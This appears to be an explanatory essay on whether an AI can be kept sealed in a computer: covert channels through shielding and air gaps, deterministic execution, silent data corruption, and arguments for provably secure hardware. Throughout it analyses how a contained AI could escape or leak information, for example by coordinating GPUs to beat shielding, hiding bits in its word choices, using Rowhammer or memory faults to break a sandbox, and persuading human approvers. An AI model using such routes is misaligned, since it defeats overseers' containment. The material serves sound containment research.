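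For a very small ratio x, log₂(1 + x) is about 1.44x. The capacity is now about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ bits per second, or roughly 45 bits per year. One bit takes about eight days to leak, and a 256-bit key takes more than five years. Whether such a small leak is harmless depends on what the receiver can do with it.

The first 10 decibels of shielding reduce the capacity by the smallest factor, from 3,460 to 1,000 bits per second. The next 10 lower it to about 138, and every further 10 divide it by about ten. The capacity reaches zero only if no signal gets through, which no finite amount of shielding guarantees.

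Zhang and colleagues' test shows how little the first layers of shielding can do. They tried wrapping their video cable, which already had some shielding, in four different materials. Even with the best, a tinned copper mesh, the receiver got 91 per cent of the bits right at 20 metres. If the errors are independent, error correction can still deliver more than half a bit of reliable information for each bit sent.

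A sender could try to compensate for shielding with better coding. In the same experiments, the signal was typically about 36 times as strong as the noise. If it could have used the whole 10-megahertz band that the receiver sampled, Shannon's limit would have been about 52 megabits per second. The researchers achieved 3.8 megabits per second with that setting, so better coding could have increased the rate at most about fourteenfold. A more intelligent sender could therefore gain some speed, but 100 decibels of shielding would reduce the rate by a much larger factor.

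Spreading a weak signal over a wider band also gains almost nothing, because the receiver then picks up more noise. The remaining option is a stronger signal, which an AI that controls a data centre may be able to produce. If 1,000 GPUs vary their current in step, and their magnetic fields line up at the receiver, the total field is 1,000 times as strong as one GPU's and the signal has a million times the power, a gain of 60 decibels. In the example, this would raise the capacity from 45 bits per year to about 1.4 bits per second. Real fields would line up less neatly, but shielding tested with one machine may be far too weak for a thousand coordinated ones.

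### Emission security in practice

Governments have long dealt with such leaks. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Labs noticed that an encrypted teletype terminal used by the US Army and Navy disturbed a nearby oscilloscope whenever someone entered a letter. According to Ben-Gurion University, the US National Security Agency discussed attacks of this kind in a 1972 article. The field became known as TEMPEST, after a US government code name. The name covers both the attacks and the standards for preventing them, many of which are secret.

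Under the standards, manufacturers reduce the equipment's emissions, and installers keep wires that carry secrets away from wires that leave the building. Distance also helps, because the power of a radio signal in open space falls with the square of the distance. Keeping an eavesdropper 100 metres away instead of 1 metre weakens the signal by 40 decibels. NATO has three classes of equipment, which roughly correspond to eavesdroppers at 1, 20 and 100 metres. Equipment in the 100-metre class can emit more because the owner controls the surrounding land.

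For the most sensitive work, organisations build shielded rooms. Continuous metal covers the walls, floor and ceiling, the door has conductive seals, and filters remove fast fluctuations from the power line. Air enters through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves much longer than the tubes are wide. Good rooms weaken radio signals by about 100 decibels, the figure in the example above. A worn door seal or a badly fitted cable can undo much of this shielding, so owners have to retest the room regularly.

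A room's rating also depends on the frequency. Metal blocks a changing field because the field induces currents in the metal that oppose the change. At 1 gigahertz, these currents flow in the outer two micrometres of a copper sheet, so even foil is thick enough to block the field. At 1 kilohertz, they reach about two millimetres deep, so a thin sheet or mesh lets much more of the field through.

Xiao and colleagues exploited this weakness with a program that alternated between arithmetic and memory operations, making the GPU's supply current vary several hundred times a second or more. With the computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, a sensor in a nearby drawer received 72 bits per second with an error rate of 0.9 per cent. Error correction lowered the error rate to less than 0.1 per cent but slowed transmission to 41 bits per second.

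Thick steel and special magnetic alloys weaken such magnetic signals, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that shielding does not affect them is too general. Distance weakens them too. At 35 centimetres, the error rate without a cage was already 5.5 per cent. When the receiver's distance from the current loop is much greater than the loop's size, each doubling of that distance divides the field by about eight. A few metres of empty floor around the cage would probably have kept this sensor from picking up the signal, though not necessarily a much better one.

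TEMPEST standards also mainly address accidental emissions. An accidental signal may appear only while a secret passes through a particular wire, and the eavesdropper can't change it. A deliberate sender can repeat a message for months and use whichever frequency the shield blocks least. The receiver can also know the form of the signal in advance, which makes it much easier to find in noise. So a room that has passed a test for accidental leaks may still let a deliberate message through. A proper test would have to include programs written to transmit.

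The same conductors can pick up signals from outside. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) demonstrated this with devices that have no radio.

### What an air gap lets through

A computer in a perfect shielded room would still need electricity. Filters stop fast fluctuations on the power line, but slow changes in consumption can pass. One remedy is to run the computer from one battery while a second charges from the mains, then swap them. An observer of the power line then learns only how much energy each battery has lost. The computer can hide even this by doing meaningless work when idle, so that it always consumes the same amount. This wastes energy, and it works only if the program that controls the meaningless work is not the one sending a message.

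A computer also has to release heat. If a rack of AI chips consumes 100 kilowatts and its cooling system pumps two litres of water through it each second, the water leaves about 12 degrees warmer than it entered. Changing the rack's power consumption by 1 per cent changes the temperature of the outgoing water by about 0.12 degrees, which an ordinary sensor in the pipe can detect. A sender could use these changes to transmit data, but only slowly, because the metal and the water take time to warm up. A large tank outside the rack would smooth out quick changes, but the sender could still use changes that last for hours or days.

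Removable media have caused much more trouble in practice than any of these physical effects. Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme by altering their speed while the operators' screens showed normal values. It is a standard example of an attack across an air gap, and CIO reports the common belief that it arrived on a removable drive. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so it could do its damage without a link back to its makers.

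Spies have used the same route to get data out. SecurityWeek reports that the security company ESET found the espionage group Pawn Storm stealing data from air-gapped computers with USB malware, and that many organisations banned USB sticks because of such threats. But a computer that nobody can update or take results from is of little use, so organisations that ban USB sticks usually need another way to move files, such as discs that they write once and inspect, or a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

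People also cross the air gap. Technicians enter the room to replace parts, and they may bring phones or follow instructions from the machine. Anyone who reads the AI's answers carries information out, which is normally the reason for running the AI. The answers can contain hidden messages, as the bill can in Lampson's confinement problem. If an AI chooses between two equally good words twenty times on a page, it can hide 20 bits there. Three such pages carry more than the shielded radio channel in the example could carry in a year.

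## Whether a sealed program can learn about the world outside

Radio, light and heat carry information out of a computer even when no one intends it. David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who posts online as davidad, argues that a program inside the computer can't observe the outside world in the same way. An outside observer can use any available physics, such as a sensitive microphone, an accurate clock or electrodes on the memory wiring, while the program has only the values it computes. If the machine correctly computes a fixed mathematical function, those values depend only on the function and its inputs, not on the machine's surroundings.

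Dalrymple sets two conditions. The first is that the program's inputs would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different builders, for example one where silicon-based octopuses invented AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition. Simulations of randomly shaped objects under Newton's laws come close and are more useful to engineers, but Dalrymple considers them riskier. The second is deterministic execution, so the same inputs always give the same results. The program gets no clock, network or random numbers, and runs on error-correcting memory.

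Dalrymple claims that under these conditions the program cannot learn any particular facts about subjects such as virology or human psychology. He considers it very difficult to prevent the program from leaking information outward, and he does not claim that these conditions do so.

Information theory makes the argument more precise. Let E be a fact about the outside world, X the program with all its inputs, and Y everything the machine computes from X. The mutual information I(E; X) is the number of bits that X reveals about E. Then

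I(E; X, Y) = I(E; X) + I(E; Y | X)

The first term on the right is the information revealed by the program and its inputs, and the second is what the physical run of the machine adds. Dalrymple's two conditions are meant to make the first and second terms zero, respectively. If both are zero, the program's intelligence makes no difference, because no amount of reasoning about X can extract information that X does not contain.

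### What the arithmetic reveals

One objection is that even deterministic code can reveal the computer's design. Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which rounds them to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If a processor splits a long sum among eight cores, the last digits of the result may reflect that split.

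Dalrymple replied that binary floating point is a natural choice that other builders would probably make too. Critics answered that each detail, such as the number of digits or the treatment of numbers very close to zero, still reveals a few bits of information.

Later experiments support the critics. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a test of how precisely a GPU adds. The test sums 1, −1 and a tiny power of two, then repeats with smaller powers until the tiny number disappears from the result. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs the order in which NumPy, a widely used library, adds numbers on one Apple chip, and confirms it bit for bit. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), rounding differences identify the model of a GPU but not the individual GPU.

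Ten bits are enough to pick one chip design out of a thousand. They might help a program find a weakness in its sandbox, though they contain no information about virology. They belong to the first term of the equation because the rounding rules are part of the function the machine computes.

Designers can remove most of these clues by choosing arithmetic that does not depend on the chip. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtained identical results from AMD and NVIDIA GPUs over 200 steps of training a language model. Its method computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end, so the order of additions does not affect the result. A program could still discover the 4-bit number format it used, which is an industry standard.

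### Determinism on parallel hardware

Training a large AI model on thousands of GPUs is not deterministic by default. As Rhyner and colleagues explain, the order of additions depends on how engineers divide the work and sometimes on which part of a GPU finishes first. The software also chooses between versions of the same operation, partly by timing them. The machine's speed can therefore affect the results even if the program has no access to a clock.

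Dalrymple expected that a careful AI lab could enforce determinism with no noticeable loss of speed. This is nearly right for repeating a run on the same equipment. In the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron Core software took 2 per cent longer when it had to repeat a run exactly. Making the results independent of the chip slows the work more, and CertiSum added between 12 and 61 per cent to the running time for larger inputs.

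In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model whose every training step anyone can replay exactly on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. They fixed the order of every sum. They also replaced numbers very close to zero with zero, because Apple's GPUs already do so. Their training ran at a seventh to a fifth of the speed of optimised software.

Hardware failures also make it harder to keep training deterministic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cluster of this size has a failure every 18 minutes. The paper's method, developed at Meta, lets the healthy groups of GPUs continue while a failed group recovers, which raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. But each failure changes how much data the next steps use, so the finished model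 depends slightly on when the hardware broke. A deterministic run would have to give up much of this gain.

### Faults as a clock

In *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, β-redex objected that Spectre, which lets sandboxed code read secrets from its surroundings, seems to be a counterexample to Dalrymple's argument. Dalrymple answered that such attacks need a timer or something that can serve as one, like memory shared between programs running at the same time. Without a timer, the code can read only the official results, which Spectre leaves unchanged. As evidence that engineers can already build deterministic sandboxes, he pointed to blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that many computers run separately and whose results must agree.

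Another objection was that Rowhammer might serve as the missing clock. In the most vulnerable module of the 2014 experiments, flipping a bit required 139,000 accesses within one refresh interval, so each access, plus any work done between accesses, had to take less than about 460 nanoseconds. A program could check for a flip to tell whether the work had taken more or less time than this.

The proposer was not sure this would work. The program would need control over its memory accesses, and the memory would have to leave bit flips uncorrected. A neural network in training has little such control, because fixed software moves its data, but an AI that runs its own code may have more. A designer who removes every known clock still assumes that nothing else in the machine can be used to measure time.

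### How many faults to expect

Dalrymple also considered the possibility that faults themselves carry information inward. He cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. The expected number of faults is then between

0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06

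These figures imply that there would probably be no memory fault during the whole run. His estimate of the training time is about right, since *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives nearly 300 GPU-years, or 2.6 million hours. However, memory studies often count each memory chip as a device, while training estimates count whole GPUs. If the government study counted chips and each GPU had 32 of them, the upper figure would rise from 0.06 to about two.

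Memory is also not the main source of undetected errors. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) finds that GPU memory on one supercomputer was about 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without warning. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, notes that error correction does not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic.

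Three sources make it possible to repeat Dalrymple's calculation with silent corruption included:

- *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or about 21 million GPU-hours.
- Salpekar and colleagues had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on 32,000 GPUs, and 5.5 per cent of these came from numerical errors or silent corruption. The table assumes eight GPUs per server.
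- Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in 1,000 of Google's chips silently corrupts data. Defective AI chips had a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, which is roughly 900 when averaged over all chips.

| Source of the rate | What it counts | Per billion device-hours | Expected in 1–3 million device-hours |
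|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's figure | Memory faults | 0.2–20 | 0.0002–0.06 |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Interruptions from silent corruption | 290 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption | 660 | 0.7–2.0 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Wrong outputs, averaged over all chips | 900 | 0.9–2.7 |

We should therefore expect about one silent corruption in a run the size of GPT-3's, and current runs are much larger. At the same rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 216 million GPU-hours, would have about 60 to 200. The two figures from Meta include only corruption that somebody noticed. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a purpose-built detector caught 63 per cent of the faults that researchers injected into one model and 71 per cent of those injected into another, but fewer than half of the smallest faults.

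Errors that the memory corrects are far more common, but the program never receives a wrong value from them. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, in *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, counted 4.37 million corrected errors in about eight months on a supercomputer with 2,592 nodes, and eight of those nodes produced more than half of the errors.

Dalrymple's second reply was that a few faults would not help the program anyway, because cosmic rays strike at random and no algorithm can turn their effects into useful knowledge about life on Earth. But many faults have other causes. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) finds no sign that cosmic rays influenced memory errors in the clusters it covers, which are 100 metres above sea level. Mitra and colleagues report that defective chips make errors repeatedly and that these errors can depend on voltage and temperature. At Meta,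 Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers.

A program could learn something about its chip from such errors, and perhaps about the temperature of the room. An accomplice could try to send it a message by heating the room, but at the median rate a defective AI chip produces a wrong output only about once every 45 days, so the message would be extremely slow. The program would also have to notice the errors, for example by doing the same calculation twice. The new figures undermine Dalrymple's claim that there would probably be no faults, but they give little reason to think that a program could learn virology from the errors.

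### Which systems the argument covers

A model trained on human text fails Dalrymple's first condition. It has already learned about people, viruses and computers, and sealing the machine does not remove this knowledge. Dalrymple gives large collections of web pages and YouTube videos as examples of careless data. Filtering would have to remove clues as well as explicit facts, because even a set of abstract mathematics problems reveals something about the people who chose them.

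An AI with tools can also learn something new about the world from each search result or file, and it may get the time from a program it can call outside the sandbox. The argument therefore applies to a system that plays Go or solves engineering puzzles in an invented physics, but not to a general-purpose assistant.

A later poster argued that boxing is easy because developers could seal an AI with little or no loss of performance, so even selfish companies would do it. Critics replied that an AI needs to know chemistry and biology to cure cancer, and needs to know how current factories work to design a better chip. Even if deterministic execution takes only 2 per cent more time, an AI that lacks this knowledge can do far fewer useful tasks.

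Deterministic execution still has some value for a model trained on text because it keeps out new facts. A sealed model may contain a great deal of information about viruses from its training, but it can get today's date only from its inputs.

### Whether the probability can be zero

The same poster made the stronger claim that a sealed AI, however powerful, has zero probability of learning facts its developers did not provide. The poster argued that removing every source of nondeterminism leaves only random errors, and that the AI cannot learn anything from random data. The poster based the point about random data on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data.

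But a random fault can help a program without carrying any information. *Using memory errors to attack a virtual machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) presented a Java program designed so that almost any error in its memory would let it take over the virtual machine, the sandbox it ran in. In the paper's tests, a single flipped bit in the program's data was enough about 70 per cent of the time. A program that escapes this way may gain access to a clock or a network connection, through which it can learn about the world outside.

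Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit, and a neural network trained by fixed software could not easily arrange its memory as the Java program did. Dalrymple's narrower claim about virology is therefore still plausible for a system like a Go program. The claim of zero probability is wrong, because it requires a machine that never makes an exploitable error, and Dalrymple concedes that engineering is never completely free of faults. Testing cannot establish that a machine never makes such an error. If a million independent test runs show no error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence.

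Developers can reduce the probability by running the same computation on two machines and comparing the results. Since a deterministic function has only one correct result, any influence that affects only one machine shows up as a difference. This works best if the machines have different chips and are in different places, because a single disturbance is then unlikely to affect both in the same way.

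AI companies already use partial versions of this check. The developers of the Laguna models regularly compare the weights held by different groups of GPUs, mainly to catch silent corruption. They also found a machine whose arithmetic errors were bad enough to cause abnormal training signals. The machine had taken part in earlier runs with only subtle symptoms. Comparing weights can miss an error that occurs before the groups average their results, because averaging gives every group the same error.

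Google repeats a training step when its measurements look suspicious. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this happened in about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is roughly one in every 6,700 training steps. Errors that do not look suspicious escape this check. Repeating every step on a second machine would catch many of them, but would at least double the computation.

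## The case for restoration, and whether the physical model can be complete

Shielded rooms, deterministic arithmetic and duplicate machines each deal with only some physical effects. The case for restoration is that a superintelligence with hardware access could deal with every effect that matters, so a proof about the model would also hold for the machine.

### Where the idea comes from

The goal appears in a 2022 online discussion about protecting the world from dangerous AI. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that many institutions and states should build this protection gradually. One example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

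In a comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked whether "way more secure" meant that AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level) had rewritten the systems to be "formally unhackable", even against hardware faults like Rowhammer. He did not say whether anyone could achieve this.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, provided the player can't turn some transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if people cannot search all its best strategies and its known mechanics do not let them easily set absolute limits on what can happen. Restoration would mean building a computer for which people can set such limits.

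*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital (a website that explained mathematics and AI safety), comes closer to the idea of restoration. Alice wants to keep a question-answering AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob objects that radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the electrons in the AI's transistors. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob keeps objecting until the AI may only prove theorems that people chose in advance, and a checking program outputs a single bit before thermite destroys it. Bob admits this might work but calls it useless, because researchers in his field rarely know which theorem they need.

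Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the case for restoration in 2024. He wants chips that "provably implement the intended digital model", so that attacks like Rowhammer cannot exploit physical effects the model leaves out. People can write such proofs, but it takes so much work that they usually try only when the stakes are high. *Provably Safe AI*, which Omohundro wrote with Ben Goldhaber, therefore recommends preparing for future AI tools that could produce a verified program in an afternoon. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that level, so writing the proofs is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Deciding what they should assume about the hardware is harder.

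### The argument in three premises

None of these writers sets out the full argument, but it needs three premises:

1. A designer can list every physical route that matters and put a bound on each.
2. A superintelligence can build a useful computer that matches this physical model, and can keep it that way.
3. The safety margins hold against the attacker in scope at a bearable cost.

If all three premises are true, the closed-world assumption holds for that machine and that attacker, within the stated bounds. Premise 2 depends on manufacturing and wear, and premise 3 depends on a contest between equals. Neither helps if premise 1 is false, because a route missing from the list has no bound.

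Suppose a machine has n listed routes along which information can leave, with capacities C₁ to Cₙ. If the routes do not interact, the total capacity is

C = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ + C_unlisted

Engineers can measure the listed routes and reduce their capacities with shielding. But even perfect measurements of these routes provide no information about C_unlisted, which premise 1 assumes is negligible. Support for that assumption has to come from the machine's design or from physics.

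### Simple machines and short lists

Most of the known failures come from machines that manufacturers optimised for speed, density and price. Packing memory cells closer together made Rowhammer worse, and designing processors to guess the next instruction made Spectre possible. A designer who cares more about security can avoid both design choices.

Software has a similar problem. According to *5 uphold voluntarism digital defense*, programmers have good boundaries to build on, but they make holes in them so that programs can cooperate, and together these holes create weaknesses that nobody understands. A computer that does only one job needs few of these holes.

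In the 2022 discussion, the sceptic who listed the preconditions for Rowhammer said engineers could already build effectively unhackable systems without superhuman AI. Another participant accepted this for a machine that plays tic-tac-toe but doubted it for one that watches the internet for rogue AIs, because that machine would have to read whatever the AIs send.

In reply, the sceptic proposed a design in which a group of computers reads the hostile traffic. To raise an alarm, a computer fills in a fixed form on a small separate chip, and only that chip can send the encrypted alert to a central supervisor. An attacker who takes over one of the computers can enter false details in the form but cannot send any other kind of message. Each computer also sends the supervisor a signal at a fixed rate, such as 100 times a second, so the supervisor notices if it crashes.

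This design leaves far fewer routes to the supervisor. Engineers have to consider only the possible contents of a form, rather than every possible network message. However, the small chip has to behave exactly as its logic describes, and the sceptic assumes that the attacker has no physical access, which would not be true of an AI with hardware access.

Restricting the attacker's software is less reliable. *(Humans, please ignore this post. Thank you for your cooperation.)* compares early versions of Rowhammer. The easier one used a cache-emptying instruction that many sandboxed programs can't issue. The post predicted that these sandboxes would stop most hardware attacks but not all. Researchers later carried out Rowhammer from web pages, whose code runs in such a sandbox. The sandbox removed one convenient way to reach the memory quickly, but it didn't make the memory cells less fragile.

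### Limits that physics sets

The list of physical channels to defend may be shorter than the list of attacks. The air-gap experiments sent messages using memory wiring, video cables, power lights and fans, and researchers will probably find more such mechanisms. But in every experiment the message left the computer as an electromagnetic field, an electric current, sound or heat. If engineers limit how much of each can cross a wall, they don't need to know how the program produced it.

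Some physical links are also too weak to matter. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls very slightly on the Moon. An AI probably can't use that pull to achieve anything. A route belongs on the list only if the sender can control it and something at the other end can respond to it.

A designer can sometimes prove a limit without predicting everything a system will do. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, its energy is

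E = ½mv² + ½kx²

When a weight moves on a spring of stiffness k without friction or outside forces, the total energy E stays constant, so the displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. A similar proof about a chip might show, without simulating every program, that a disturbance never grows large enough to flip a bit.

It is difficult to get a limit tight enough to be useful. Omohundro describes a simple method that tracks only the range of each quantity. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In a model of a memory chip, such overestimates could accumulate until the method can't rule out a bit flip, even if the chip is sound. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other, and Omohundro expects AI to be good at finding them.

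Some physical limits probably apply to a superintelligence as much as to people. Another thought experiment in the set that includes the forbidden memory is about whether a superintelligence could travel much faster than light. The answer given is no, because such travel appears to be physically impossible and because fast travellers would have filled the universe, which nobody seems to have done. Commenters disputed the second reason, since the universe would also look empty if life were extremely rare.

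The light-speed limit is a law of physics, but "a transistor acts as a switch" describes how people intend to use a transistor. A program that makes a transistor do something else breaks no physical law.

### RAND's proposal and its critics

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a report for the American research organisation RAND. They suggest basing defences against a superintelligence on three kinds of limit, which come from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

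In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept messages between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan progresses from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, install Faraday shielding, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally switch to a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. To encrypt the message, Alice flips its bits wherever the key has a 1. If AIvan intercepts the four bits 0110, the original could be any of the 16 four-bit messages, each as likely as it was before the interception. The intercepted text contains no information about the message beyond its length, so more computing power does not help.

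Computational limits are a less reliable barrier to attackers. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, however large. But an attacker needs to solve only one case, which may be easy.

Even the one-time pad protects a message only in transit. Alice and Bob each keep a copy of the key, and AIvan can read the message after stealing either copy. If AIvan has discovered new physics, it might be able to steal one through the shielding. The pad therefore replaces a mathematical question with the physical question of whether both copies are secure, and the answer depends on premise 1.

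Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and to increase the chance of detection, but they do not promise perfect protection. Their goal is weaker than restoration and easier to reach, but it also depends partly on a good list of attack routes. Defenders can't make a route harder to use if they don't know about it, and they probably have no alarm on it.

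A commentary on the report objects that many of its safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and attackers can get around Faraday cages and encryption by manipulating the people who use them. The commentary adds that a bandwidth limit may not help if the AI needs to send very little data.

These examples show that ordinary installations are insecure, and they count heavily against the report's suggestion that many existing safeguards might be enough. They are weaker evidence against the limits. Stuxnet probably travelled on a removable drive, which any careful list of channels would include, and a person opening the door of a Faraday cage does not show that its metal fails to block signals.

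The commentary is more optimistic about requiring several people to approve an action. If an AI has an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading each of five people, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But the chances may not be independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one argument works on everybody, adding more people can't bring the risk below 5 per cent.

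The critics also doubt that there will be time for RAND's approach, which requires engineers to reassess their defences repeatedly. This could take years, while AI may improve much faster. A superintelligence that maintained the defences itself could keep up, but people would then have to trust its assessments.

### Attacks that cross layers

Another objection is that nobody can find all the routes by studying one abstraction layer at a time. A program on an air-gapped server can change the speed of a hard disk so that a nearby microphone picks up a message. The changes in disk speed look harmless to a software engineer, and the microphone looks harmless to someone inspecting the hardware, so only someone who considers both would notice the leak.

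The division of labour among human engineers makes this worse. Jacob, Casey and Melaragno write in *Cybersecurity Architecture* that hardware and software engineers rarely talk to each other and know little about each other's work. A superintelligence could know both fields equally well. The person who made the cross-layer objection concluded that anything less than a superintelligence could hardly build a complicated system that would withstand one, which leaves open whether a superintelligence could.

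Knowing every field does not reduce the number of ways physical effects can combine. A machine with 100 relevant effects has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing each group with every program is impossible, so even a superintelligence would need general limits that cover many combinations at once.

Such a limit is easy to find for the hard disk. The message has to leave the room as sound, so a sufficiently soundproof wall stops it, whatever the program does with the disk. The cross-layer objection, which is strong against a list of mechanisms, is therefore much weaker against a list of what can pass through a wall.

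Rowhammer is different because the disturbance never leaves the chip. A designer would have to limit what passes between billions of neighbouring cells, and there is no room to shield each one. The cells also share wires, so opening one row can disturb thousands of others. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend for leaks into and out of a machine than for changes to the computation inside it, which are the subject of the thought experiment about forbidden memory.

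### The sealed room

One online exchange tested premise 1 on a concrete design. A researcher had proposed an AI that works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about the rewards it receives before the door opens. If nothing can leave the room until then, the AI has no reason to influence the world outside. A critic doubted that the door was secure, so the researcher described a more secure room.

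The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a vacuum, a concrete box, a second vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, and the operator reads its screen through the glass and types by blocking laser beams with a hand. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the room. Blocking one particular beam ends the session, which fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

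The researcher assumed that information can leave only through moving matter, light or gravitational waves, and that a person can't produce useful nuclear energy with only their body and clothes. Matter can't get out without letting air into a vacuum. The Faraday cage stops light. For faint sound and gravitational waves, the researcher proposed making enough random noise outside to hide any signal the operator has the energy to send.

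The researcher had not calculated how much noise this would take, but Shannon's theory gives a worst case. A receiver needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit to pick up a signal against thermal noise at room temperature. A person's body releases about 100 watts. If the operator could turn all of this into a signal, the walls would have to weaken it by about 275 decibels to limit the leak to one bit a day. A good shielded room weakens signals by 100 decibels, and extra noise outside would make up some of the difference.

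The researcher guessed correctly that gravitational waves would need almost no extra noise. If the operator spun two 5-kilogram weights at arm's length once a second, the weights would emit about 10⁻⁴⁵ watts of gravitational waves, or one quantum about every 40,000 years.

However, the design overlooks at least three effects of well-known physics:

- **Slow magnetic fields.** These can pass through a Faraday cage, as the GPU experiment by Xiao and colleagues showed.
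- **Ordinary gravity.** If a 70-kilogram operator moves from five metres to four metres away from a sensor, the pull on the sensor changes by about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. This is close to the limit of the best gravity meters, and no wall blocks it. Heavy objects moving at random outside the room could hide the change.
- **Heat.** The researcher suggested cooling the room with ice, and about a kilogram an hour would absorb the operator's body heat. A 500-watt computer would warm ten tonnes of surrounding concrete by about 5 degrees a day. A 100-kilowatt rack of AI chips would warm it by nearly 1,000 degrees a day, so a useful room for modern AI would need a cooling system that carries heat outside.

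The critic pointed out that the computer, the power supply, the cooling and the air supply might all carry signals. The researcher then put the power supply inside the wall too and proposed capping the computer's power consumption. The exchange improved the list, but the remaining gaps suggest that two thoughtful people can easily miss routes that physicists would recognise.

The critic's main objection was more fundamental. A proof can show that something is impossible only under some theory of physics, and a superintelligence may understand physics better than people do. It might even discover how to build an Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical faster-than-light engine that would require negative energy. The researcher replied that people can still estimate how likely the theory is to be right. In symbols,

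P(leak) ≤ P(leak | the theory is right) + P(the theory is wrong in a way the AI can use)

The first term on the right is the probability of a leak if the theory is right, which a proof and good engineering can reduce. They can't reduce the second term, but the researcher thought it extremely small for a person or computer with limited energy. The researcher has the better argument here, because a small chance that the theory is wrong doesn't make the proof useless. But all the gaps in the design belong to the first term, which neither of them considered carefully enough.

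The researcher also claimed at first that an unknown kind of signal would be harmless if nobody outside could detect it. The critic answered that such a signal might still move matter or affect another channel, and the researcher agreed.

### Unknown physics and omitted physics

In another exchange about Rowhammer, someone described three steps to provably secure hardware, but wasn't sure which would be hardest: working out the fundamental laws of physics, entering a complete description of the hardware, and constructing the proof. Unknown physics, meaning laws that nobody has discovered, is a problem for the first step, while omitted physics, which is known to science but missing from the model, is a problem for the second.

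For the hardware in question, the first step is nearly complete. Omohundro relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in a paper that current theory covers everything in everyday life. The theory should hold at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, except in extreme conditions such as those near black holes. An electron in a one-volt circuit gains one electronvolt, about a hundred-billionth of this limit. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, which has 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets, to reach energies above the limit. An AI confined to a computer has nothing comparable, and overseers would probably notice if an AI with factories started to build such a machine.

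The surprises that critics cite against premise 1 all concern the second step.

| Surprise | What the model assumed | What it omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Each memory cell keeps its own bit | Electrical disturbance between nearby cells |
| Spectre | Only a program's official results matter | Timing differences that the processor's own design creates |
| Radio from memory wiring | A computer without a transmitter sends no radio | Changing currents radiate |
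| Key from a power light | The light shows only whether a device is on | Its brightness varies with the supply voltage |
| Signal through a Faraday cage | The cage blocks every field | Slow magnetic fields pass through thin metal |

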